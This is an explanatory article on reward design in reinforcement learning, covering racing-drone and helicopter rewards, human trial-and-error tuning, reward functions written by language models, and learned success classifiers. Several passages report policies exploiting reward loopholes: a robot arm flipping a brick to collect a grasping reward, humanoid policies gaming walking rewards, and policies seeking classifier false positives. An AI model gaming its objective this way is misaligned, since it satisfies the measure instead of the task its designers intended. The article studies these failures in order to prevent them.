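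The reward also needs a large crash penalty. Every other reward is zero or negative, so without one, a helicopter that crashed early would avoid all the later penalties. Ng and colleagues set the penalty at 50,000. They counted a crash whenever the simulated helicopter reached a state where the simulator had too little data to predict what came next.

On its first real flight, the policy kept the helicopter stable, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. Ng and colleagues then tried three maneuvers from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition. Keeping the hovering reward and moving its target along the desired path creates a problem, because a helicopter chasing a moving target always lags behind it. The formula penalizes a helicopter that is exactly on the path but 2 meters behind the target as much as one that has drifted 2 meters off course.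 A policy might then fly more aggressively to remove what Ng and colleagues call a fake "error", and become less accurate in other directions.

They rewrote the reward to measure the helicopter's distance from the matching point on the path, regardless of where the target was supposed to be at that moment. To keep the helicopter moving, they added a potential-based shaping reward for progress. The retrained policy flew all three maneuvers fairly accurately. For flips and rolls, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* used a pilot's flights to help find the reward.

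### The four terms of Swift's reward

In drone racing, pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions using only its own sensors and computer. Its reward has four terms:

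| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) | Rewards getting closer to the center of the next gate |
| Perception | λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴) | Rewards pointing the camera at the next gate |
| Commands | λ₄ × rotation rate + λ₅ × (change in command)² | Penalizes fast rotation and abrupt commands |
| Crash | −5 | Penalizes a collision or leaving the flight area, and ends the rollout |

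dₜ is the distance to the gate at step t, and δ is the angle between the camera's axis and the gate. The weights λ₃, λ₄ and λ₅ must be negative for the terms to work as described. Because of the fourth power, the perception reward hardly changes at small angles, then drops quickly as the angle grows.

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich. Each race was three laps of a 75-meter track with seven gates. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its best race time was half a second faster than Vanover's, the best human time. Over a single lap, the gap was 0.16 seconds.

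Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from hitting the opponent, and only two from being slower. The true objective is to win, but the reward has no term for winning. The policy also received no information about the other drone, so it always flew for the fastest expected time. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift may take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

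### Where the pressure for speed comes from

The progress term does not reward speed on its own. When it is summed between two gates, the intermediate distances cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving the starting distance minus the final one. The final distance is close to zero when the drone passes through the gate, so the drone earns roughly the distance between the gates. With λ₁ = 1, it earns about 75 for a 75-meter lap, whether the lap takes 5 seconds or a minute.

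The time limit and the discount factor create the incentive to fly fast. Swift's training rollouts lasted at most 1,500 steps. Suppose each step is 1/50 of a second, so a full rollout lasts 30 seconds. A drone that flies 5-second laps completes six and earns 6 × 75 = 450, while one that flies 6-second laps completes five and earns 375. Discounting favors speed even within a single lap. With an illustrative γ of 0.99 per step, the 5-second lap is worth 27.6 and the 6-second lap 23.8.

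An engineer who removed both sources of pressure, for example by ending each rollout after one undiscounted lap, would get a slow drone, because the perception term adds reward at every step and a longer lap has more steps. Even with a time limit, a drone could hover in front of a gate and collect that reward, much as some cars trained on Roach's reward collected reward at red lights. The perception weight therefore has to stay small compared with the reward a drone can get for making progress.

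By the same arithmetic, the crash penalty is a small part of what the drone loses by crashing. At 15 meters per second, the drone earns 0.3 per step, and with γ = 0.99 its discounted future reward is about 30. A crash forfeits all of that, and the penalty subtracts only 5 more. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which trains a racing policy directly on camera images, reports that collision penalties hindered learning and had no benefit over ending the rollout. Ending the rollout deters crashes only if the drone can expect positive rewards. The helicopter's rewards are all zero or negative, so without a penalty it could increase its total reward by crashing.

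Swift's reward can also rank a long flight that ends in a crash above staying on the podium. That is a serious flaw in a driving reward, but it matched the rules of these races, where the drone that had flown farther won if both crashed and couldn't continue.

### A better objective or a better optimizer?

Before reinforcement learning, the fastest autonomous drones used *optimal control*, which computes commands from a mathematical model of the aircraft. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two such methods. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every instant, then minimizes the squared distance from that plan. *Contouring control* follows a planned path but sets its own timing.

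The learned policy had no plan to follow. Its reward was progress toward the next gate minus 0.01 times the rotation rate, with −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing. Song and colleagues did not use lap time itself as the reward because it is too sparse.

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
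| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three controllers were built on the simple model, and the learned policy was the slowest on that model. It had an advantage when the drone behaved differently from the model. Engineers can make the older methods fly reliably by making them more cautious, but in earlier work this meant slower real lap times of 6.12 seconds for trajectory tracking and 5.8 seconds for contouring control.

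Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning won because it was the better optimizer or because it had a different objective. They first trained a policy to track the planned trajectory, using the same cost function as the optimal controller, and it tracked the plan less closely than the controller did. Next they kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the objective. The policy trained to track the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained on gate progress passed every gate. Neither policy had trained with randomized physics, so randomization can't explain the difference.

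The reason is much the same as for the helicopter's fake error. The fastest planned flight uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. Once the real drone falls behind, a tracking controller steers toward a point it may not be able to reach, and the drone can cut a corner and hit a gate. Under the gate-progress reward, a late drone has no planned point to catch up with, so it gets the most reward by flying well from wherever it is.

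Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimized a better objective, gate progress. The experiments support this, but classical optimal control cannot handle that objective, so being able to use it is itself an advantage of the learning algorithm. Gate progress is also still a stand-in for lap time, though it constrains the flight less than a planned trajectory does.

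A similar reward has worked in car racing. *Race to Recovery* (2026) notes that the first policy with superhuman lap times in the video game Gran Turismo was trained with a reward for progress along the center of the track and a penalty for hitting walls. This reward is essentially the objective of contouring control, without the separate planner.

### Racing rewards since 2025

The strongest recent result comes from a competition that the winning team did not organize. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions in successive heats. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone, which used a single camera and an inertial sensor, flew its fastest two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached a top speed of about 100 km/h. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*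 (DeGeurin, 2026) calls it the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international competition. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three humans in those heats, or for either drone in the final, so reliability mattered at least as much as speed.

The team trained six policies with different hand-set reward weights, physics randomization and training settings. The most reliable one completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, with a best time of about 23 seconds. The team used its safer policies to recalibrate the camera after a crash or repair, and the fastest policy for the later races against humans. It made the fastest policy by retraining a copy of the second-fastest with the progress weight lowered from 1 to 0. A plausible reason for dropping the progress term is that a policy that can already complete the track no longer needs it to find the gates.

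A rival entry in the same championship planned its flights instead. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) gives its top speed in the main time trial as 43.2 km/h. The two systems also differed in how they estimated their position, so the gap in speed is only weak evidence about their objectives.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) questioned whether racing needs a progress term. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, they trained two drones against each other. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. They kept the penalties for crashes and fast rotation.

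For a drone training alone on a clear track, the progress reward worked better than the sparse reward. On the simpler of two tracks, laps took 4.76 seconds with the progress reward and 5.29 seconds with the sparse reward. But when the researchers added obstacles that forced the drone to move away from a gate before reaching it, the policy trained on progress failed every run on both tracks. Like the lane-centering potential for cars, the progress term penalizes a detour, then cancels the penalty when the drone comes back. But a policy in training receives the penalty first, and recovers the lost reward only if it gets around the obstacle.

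Without an opponent, the sparse reward succeeded in 98% of runs on the simpler track with obstacles but in none on the harder one. With an opponent, its policies won an average of 91% of their simulated races. They also adjusted their speed to the opponent, which Swift could not do. On the harder track, the drone averaged 5.9 meters per second against a competitive opponent and slowed to 5.3 once the opponent had crashed, although the reward has no term for risk. In real flights, its average speed differed from the simulated speed by 0.43 meters per second, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained on progress. However, Pasumarti and colleagues flew only three real races per pairing, and their drone drew all three against a weak, erratic opponent, twice crashing when it had a clear lead.

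*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds terms to a dense reward. One penalizes flying too close to an opponent, another rewards race position, and the penalty for hitting a wall or another drone grows with the speed of impact. So far, both approaches have produced drones that race tactically.

### Terms that exist for the hardware

Some terms are in a racing reward only because the policy has to work outside the simulator. The clearest example is the camera term in Swift's reward, which encourages the drone to keep the next gate in view. Swift had to estimate its position from its own sensors, and seeing the gate makes that estimate more accurate. Looking at the gate gains nothing in a simulator that supplies the exact position. Song and colleagues' drone got its position from a motion-capture system in the room, and its reward has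 no camera term.

Bahnam and colleagues say they need a penalty for looking away from the gates because vision and control are separate in their system. Their control network takes a position estimate as input and treats it as perfect, so without the penalty it would not learn to keep the gates in view. They suggest training one network to map images to motor commands. *SkyDreamer* does this, and its reward consists of progress, a rotation penalty and a bonus for passing near the center of a gate, with no term for where the camera points.

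Penalties on rotation and abrupt commands serve a similar purpose. A simulated drone can often tolerate violent commands that cause trouble on a real one. On the Delft drone, hard maneuvers and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which corrupted the position estimate and caused several crashes. The team's two fastest policies were trained with the largest reward weights on keeping the gates in view and avoiding sudden changes in the motor commands.

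Real drone races start from a raised podium, but *SkyDreamer*'s simulator does not model contact between the drone and the podium. *SkyDreamer* therefore changes the simulated collision rule so that the policy learns to climb before accelerating toward the first gate.

A well-chosen reward is not enough to make a policy work on hardware. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, policies trained only in an idealized simulator could not complete a lap once the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. Swift succeeded after further training in a simulator corrected with about 50 seconds of real flight data.

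### Smoothness, style and comfort

In racing, an engineer can choose the reward's weight on smoothness by trying several values, flying the resulting policies and keeping the fastest one that is reliable enough. This method doesn't work when people want smoothness for its own sake, for example because the drone carries a film camera or a passenger.

The designer then has to guess the formula itself. Swift's reward, for example, penalizes the squared change in command, so a hundred changes of 0.1 add up to the same penalty as a single change of 1. At 50 steps per second, the hundred small changes are two seconds of faint trembling, while the single large one is a sudden jolt. A passenger would be unlikely to consider them equal. Using the fourth power instead of the square would penalize the jolt a hundred times as much as the trembling, but physics doesn't determine which exponent matches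 what a passenger feels.

Bahnam and colleagues expect that slight changes to their reward would produce smooth, efficient flight for everyday drones. That is plausible for efficiency, since energy use is easy to measure. Style is harder because a motion that ruins one maneuver, such as fast rotation in a hover, can be necessary in another, such as a flip. For the powerloop, an acrobatic maneuver in which a drone flies a vertical loop, a hand-written reward agreed with people's choices between pairs of flights only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

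## Tuning a hand-written reward, or having a language model write it

An engineer who can't derive a weight or an exponent from physics has to find it by experiment. Usually, the engineer writes a reward, trains a policy on it, watches the policy, changes whichever term seems at fault, and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the field's joke name for this process, "graduate student descent". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same practice in driving research.

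### What a round costs

How long a round takes depends mostly on how long a policy takes to train. In Booth and colleagues' small grid world, training a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes. The large driving runs took a week or more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a training time of about ten days for Gran Turismo Sophy, a policy that outraced top human players in the racing game Gran Turismo. Each run occupies one data-center GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so an engineer with one such set of machines could try about 36 rewards a year.

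Figures for human time are much scarcer. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues mention only "countless hours" of expert reward design. In Booth and colleagues' study, where training runs took minutes, participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards in a one-hour session.

Engineers can save time during the search by shortening training runs, but the reward that looks best after a short run may not be the best after a long one.

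### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people go through the loop. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Here are the true objective and two participants' attempts:

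| State | True objective | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone, but 97% of participants added shaping. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy fails the task on at least some layouts of the grid. Booth and colleagues computed those best policies directly, so bad luck in training can't explain the failures.

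Participant A's reward works when the food and water are close together. On the worst layout of the 4 × 4 grid, they are nine steps apart, and an agent that leaves the water has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. Staying by the water earns about 0.5 per step without that risk, so the best policy under this reward is to stay there and go hungry. The best policy under participant B's reward is also to keep drinking.

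Participant B had ranked the four states from best to worst and given them numbers to match. Most participants (83%) reasoned like this at some point, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a rollout. But the algorithm maximizes that sum, so a mildly good state that an agent can occupy for 200 steps can earn more total reward than an excellent one it reaches only briefly. The experts in this study had only four numbers to choose, and they still made much the same mistake as the one that sent the simulated bicycle around in circles.

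### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well with one learning algorithm can fail with another. They trained a basic algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and counted the agent's not-hungry steps during training. The ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward led to about 94,000 not-hungry steps at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. When they tried 107 of the participants' own rewards with four different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

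The participants' final choices showed the same problem, though this evidence is weaker. Of 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid on the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. But "better" could mean as little as four more not-hungry steps per 200-step rollout. These counts cover all of training, so both slow learning and bad final behavior lower them. It is also sensible for people to pick the reward that suits their own algorithm if they never plan to change algorithms.

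The effect extends beyond toy grids to driving, where the shaped Roach reward beat the simple CaRL reward at one batch size and lost badly to it at another. Anyone who borrows a published reward should expect to tune it again. Booth and colleagues suggest defining one fixed reward that states the task, for evaluation, and a second that can be adjusted to help the algorithm learn.

### A brick turned upside down

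Watching the policy is the step in the loop that catches loopholes. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one, in rollouts of 150 steps (7.5 seconds). A sparse reward for finished stacks taught the policy nothing, so they added rewards for the stages on the way:

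| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingertips are around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues reason that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it. This is true of the whole brick, but the reward formula has to use the height of one part of it, and at one stage of the design they picked the wrong part. A later summary by DeepMind (2020) identifies that part as the bottom face.

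Turning the brick upside down raises its bottom face from height zero to the full height of the brick, so the grasp condition can hold while the brick lies on the table. The policy learned to flip the brick over and collect the grasping reward.

Stacking still earned more reward than flipping. If a flip takes one second, the remaining 130 steps earn 130 × 0.25 = 32.5 without discounting, while policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100. Presumably the policy found the flip first because it is much easier, and the reward for flipping then left little incentive to explore further. An engineer could read "brick at least 3 cm above the table" many times without seeing the problem, but a few seconds of video make it obvious. Measuring the height of the brick's center would have prevented this, since the center is equally high either way up.

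Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward shortly before the stacking reward began. Their final formula adds a term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the other brick. They also avoided most of this tuning by starting rollouts partway through successful attempts by an already trained policy. The plain reward for a finished stack was then enough, and training took about a tenth of the data.

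### Handing the loop to a language model

A language model can take over the writing and editing of the formula. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that many later systems follow:

1. The prompt describes the task in words and includes the simulator code that defines the robot's observations, so the model knows which variables it can use.
2. The model, GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions independently. Each one returns the total reward and the value of every term.
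3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each reward whose code runs.
4. A *fitness function*, which is a ready-made formula for the true objective, scores the policies. For opening a cabinet, it is 1 once the door has moved past a set point and 0 before that.
5. The best reward goes back into the prompt, along with its fitness score and the values of its terms at several points in training. The prompt also includes advice, such as rescaling or dropping a term whose value never changes.
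6. The model writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

Ma, Liang and colleagues did five runs per task, of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. Each run took less than a day on eight GPUs. Generating many candidates matters because they differ so much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run of Eureka in which the same prompt produced eight rewards for pressing a button. The best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

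Eureka's rewards matched or beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because Eureka searched hundreds of candidates for the highest score on the same fitness function used in the comparison. On the other hand, the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards.

Searching by score can also select odd formulas. One Eureka reward, for turning an object in a robot hand, contains an "angular velocity penalty" that applies when the object spins faster than 0.5. The penalty is largest just above that speed and shrinks as the object spins faster, which is nearly the reverse of what its name suggests. At a speed of 1.5, it is less than a hundredth as large. The search can continue without anyone noticing this, though people can read the code.

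Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, took the method to real robots. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors, so they added an instruction to the prompt asking for safe, smooth behavior. They also had the model choose how widely to vary the simulator's physics during training. They then measured how fast a four-legged robot walked on a 5-meter track:

| Reward | Variation in physics | Real speed (m/s) |
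|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by the model | 1.66 on average, 1.83 at best |

The safety instruction appears to have determined whether the robot walked at all. But under the same human-designed physics settings, a robot trained with the model's reward was hardly faster than one trained with the human reward, so most of the speed advantage came from the choice of physics settings. DrEureka's headline comparison is therefore weak evidence that language models write better rewards than people do, but better evidence that they can write adequate ones for a new task. The same method, with no earlier reward to copy, trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds in the lab.

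### Gran Turismo without a fitness function

Eureka's need for a fitness function limits its use, because for many tasks the function is as hard to write as the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (a different Ma) did without one and gave their system only a goal in words: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They aimed to beat Sophy, whose reward had been refined by experts over time. That reward has eight terms, including progress, passing, leaving the track and jerky steering. One term is meant to penalize collisions caused by Sophy's car, by subtracting the square of the difference in velocity.

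Each round of the automated system has five stages.

GPT-4o generates candidate reward functions from the names, types and descriptions of the game's variables. It first describes the reward terms in words, then writes the code and sets the weights. The system tests the code on random inputs and sends any errors back to GPT-4o for repair. This process produces ten working candidates.

**Filtering.** To save training time, the system keeps only five of the ten candidate reward functions. It scores pairs of recorded drives from earlier rounds with each candidate and checks how often the candidate gives the higher score to the drive the judge chose, using a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

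**Training.** The system trains a policy on each of the five rewards for a fifth of Sophy's training time, or about two days.

A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of policies. It receives up to three minutes of video of each policy, in 15-second clips, along with data on the car's state, and describes the differences clip by clip. A language model then uses the descriptions to pick the policy that drove better, and a statistical model turns the ten results into a ranking.

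One of the researchers watches the winning policy and writes comments. The comments go into the next prompt, along with the winning reward and its training record.

After four rounds, the final reward is used for a full-length training run. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times. They tested each resulting policy in 100 four-lap races, which it started in last place behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers, and kept the middle half of the results. A policy that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy policies counted as finishing last. They also tested two reduced versions of the system.

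| | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed better than Sophy | Best policy's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full search, without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The test favored Sophy because Sophy's own policies set the limits. It is impressive that three of ten automatically written rewards beat it, although someone still has to work out which three.

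The human comments seem to have mattered more than the search. Without them, only three runs stayed within the limits, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference between using ten candidates per round and using one could easily be due to chance. Each run needed at most four written comments, which is very little work. However, a researcher on the project wrote them, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues did not test whether a newcomer's comments would work as well.

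The vision-language model agreed with human raters almost as often as they agreed with each other (74% of pairs versus 79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.1, so newer ones may be better at judging from video alone.

The filter probably contributed little. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that it needs about 100 comparisons to predict the better reward with accuracy well above chance, and each run collected only 40. The system may therefore have discarded half of its candidates almost at random.

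Good rewards differed from bad ones mainly in their weights. All 200 rewards that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues analyzed had terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track. By changing only the weights, they could make almost any of these rewards correlate nearly perfectly with the best one on recorded drives. They then retrained policies on two poor rewards adjusted this way. One policy improved, while the other placed better but collided more often, so even near-perfect agreement on recorded drives did not guarantee the same behavior after training.

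Training twenty policies for a fifth of the full length takes as much computing time as four complete Sophy runs, or about 40 days on one set of machines. The final training run comes on top of that, so the search did not save computing time.

### What the search contributes

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how much the details of such systems matter. It rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework, compared six of them with equal training budgets, and switched 30 design choices on and off. Only four choices clearly helped, and they are simple ones:

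- saving the policy from the point in training when its own reward peaked
- summarizing the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and these rounds mainly adjust the weights. This fits the Gran Turismo result. The researchers then added five simple choices to an existing method after trying only 24 configurations. Two versions of the resulting method ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and the search that produced the second-place version had no access to the benchmark's score.

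These searches also produced policies that exploited the loopholes in HumanoidBench's walking and crawling rewards. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Eureka's fitness function for a running humanoid has a similar loophole because it counts only forward progress. When a person replaced the automatic feedback with written comments about the gait, the robot ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 raters preferred it.

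### What is left for people to do

Automation removes most of the coding and the search for weights. This helps because experts did both badly in Booth and colleagues' study. The remaining work is mostly setting up the loop.

Someone has to provide useful variables for the reward formula. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming and describing the game's variables before the language model saw them. Someone also has to decide what counts as good behavior, either by writing a fitness function or by watching the policies. If Eureka's fitness function had measured the height of the wrong face of a brick, the search would have favored rewards that taught the robot to flip the brick.

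The loop also needs a simulator because it trains many policies that nobody will use. Popov and colleagues estimated that learning to stack bricks from scratch would take just under ten hours on 16 real arms. One Eureka run tries 80 rewards, so at ten hours each it would occupy all 16 arms day and night for about 33 days, with people on hand to reset the bricks and repair the arms. And if the robots had only cameras, the language model would have no brick height to put in the formula.

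## Training a success classifier and using it as the reward

A robot with only a camera can't directly measure the height of a brick, but a person can see in the image whether the brick is stacked. A success classifier, usually a neural network, learns to make this judgment from labeled images. Its output, p, is the estimated probability that the task is complete. Getting a reliable reward from the network is harder than training it, which is quick.

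### From labeled images to a reward

HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms directly on real hardware, is a good example of the procedure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps. (This is a separate project from *CriticHack*. The journal *Science Robotics* published it in 2025.)

The engineer first chooses cameras that show whether the task is done. Cameras on the robot's wrist are often enough, and side cameras can cover what they miss. A bad choice of cameras is hard to fix later, because more training won't help a classifier detect a gap hidden behind the robot's arm. The engineer then crops each image to the area that matters and shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels.

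An operator then steers the robot through the task by remote control and collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes roughly ten attempts of ten seconds each, usually about five minutes in total.

The next step is to train the network on these images by minimizing the *cross-entropy*:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of images, pᵢ is the network's output for image i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For each image, yᵢ makes one of the two terms zero. A failure with an output of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, while a failure with an output of 0.99 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

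The engineer then has to turn p into a reward. One option is log p. Another is to give 1 when p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Classifier output p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward log p | −6.9 | −4.6 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Reward with a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with a threshold of 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as going from 0.1 to 1, which can guide a policy that is still far from success. Singh and colleagues note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches its goal. But a neural network's output can also jump abruptly from "failure" to "success", so Singh and colleagues smoothed it by training the classifier on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. In simulation,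 this helped a lot on two tasks and hurt slightly on a third.

Since log p is never positive, a policy can raise its return by ending the rollout early, as with the helicopter's hovering reward. The thresholded reward doesn't have this problem, but it gives no guidance before the first success. HIL-SERL uses the thresholded reward and, in grasping tasks, subtracts a small hand-written penalty for gripper actions to discourage needless opening and closing.

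Finally, the engineer looks for images of failures that the classifier scores as successes, called *hard negatives*, labels them as failures and retrains the classifier. For a memory card, a hard negative might show the card resting on its slot without being inserted. Luo and colleagues collect extra hard negatives when a classifier needs them, as well as images of successes that it misses.

### What 95% accuracy means for a rollout

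HIL-SERL's classifiers generally reach more than 95% accuracy on evaluation images. For comparison, a classifier that labeled every image a failure would be right on 1,000 of the 1,200 training images, or 83%.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that have different effects. On 1,200 images with the same mix, a classifier with 95% accuracy makes 60 errors. If all 60 are false negatives, it misses 30% of the successes, which slows learning. If all 60 are false positives, it rewards 6% of the failures, which can teach the policy the wrong behavior.

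Even a much lower false-positive rate can be a problem, because the classifier checks every frame of a rollout. Suppose it wrongly scores 1% of failure frames as successes, and a failed rollout has 100 frames. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false success would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Real errors are correlated because consecutive frames look almost the same. If the 100 frames behave like ten blocks of ten identical frames, the probability of a false success falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. If all the frames in a rollout are right or wrong together, it falls to 0.01. A 1% error rate per frame can therefore produce a false success in anywhere from 1% to 63% of failed rollouts, and an engineer has to count errors per rollout to find the actual rate.

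The effect of false successes also depends on how often the policy completes the task. Early in training, it might do so in only 2% of its rollouts. If the classifier labels 9.6% of the failures as successes, about four out of five rewarded rollouts would be failures.

Requiring two positive frames in a row would cut the 63% to about 1% if errors were independent, but it is less effective when errors are correlated, and it would do nothing about errors that last for ten frames. Long-lasting errors are also the easiest for a policy to exploit, because they occur in a particular scene that the robot can return to.

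### Why a policy exploits a fixed classifier

These figures all apply to a policy that encounters the classifier's errors by chance. False positives become more common during training because the policy drifts toward the scenes that produce them.

How easily this happens depends on the failures in the training set. Early on, researchers often collected them by running a random policy. A randomly moving arm rarely pushes a block anywhere useful, so most of the failure images show the block near its starting point. The network can then separate successes from failures by any difference between the two sets of images, including irrelevant ones such as the arm's position. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure examples cover every kind of state the robot could reach, which nobody can collect in advance.

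### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed collecting the failures during training instead. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Retrain the classifier to separate the user's success examples from the policy's states, treating all of the latter as failures.
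3. Update the policy using the new classifier.

If the policy finds a scene that fools the classifier, it visits that scene often. The scene then makes up a large part of the failure data, and the classifier's score for it drops.

A policy that starts to succeed will have its real successes labeled as failures as well. This does less damage than one might expect. Suppose a scene makes up a share q of the success examples and a share m of the policy's states. With equal amounts of data from each source, the best possible classifier outputs

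D = q / (q + m)

The classifier gives 0.98 to a successful scene that makes up 5% of the examples and 0.1% of the policy's states. That score falls to 0.5 once the policy reaches the scene as often as it appears in the examples. A false success that makes up 20% of the policy's states and none of the examples gets 0, so the real success still ranks higher.

VICE also corrects for the falling score. It builds the classifier as D = f/(f + π), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the action it took. The algorithm already knows π, so the network only has to learn f, the estimate of success. The reward is

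log D − log(1 − D) = log f − log π

The first term is the earlier log-probability reward, up to a constant, and the second encourages varied actions. Methods that train discriminators on whole demonstrations use the same alternating scheme.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 meters away, and pushing an object to a target. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five training runs.

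| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely got closer to its goal. On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than the true sparse reward, presumably because its graded output guides the policy before it first succeeds. The ant's results varied a lot between runs. On the pushing task, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward that combines the distances from arm to object and from object to target. The hand-written reward needs the object's exact position, while VICE needed 10,000 examples of success.

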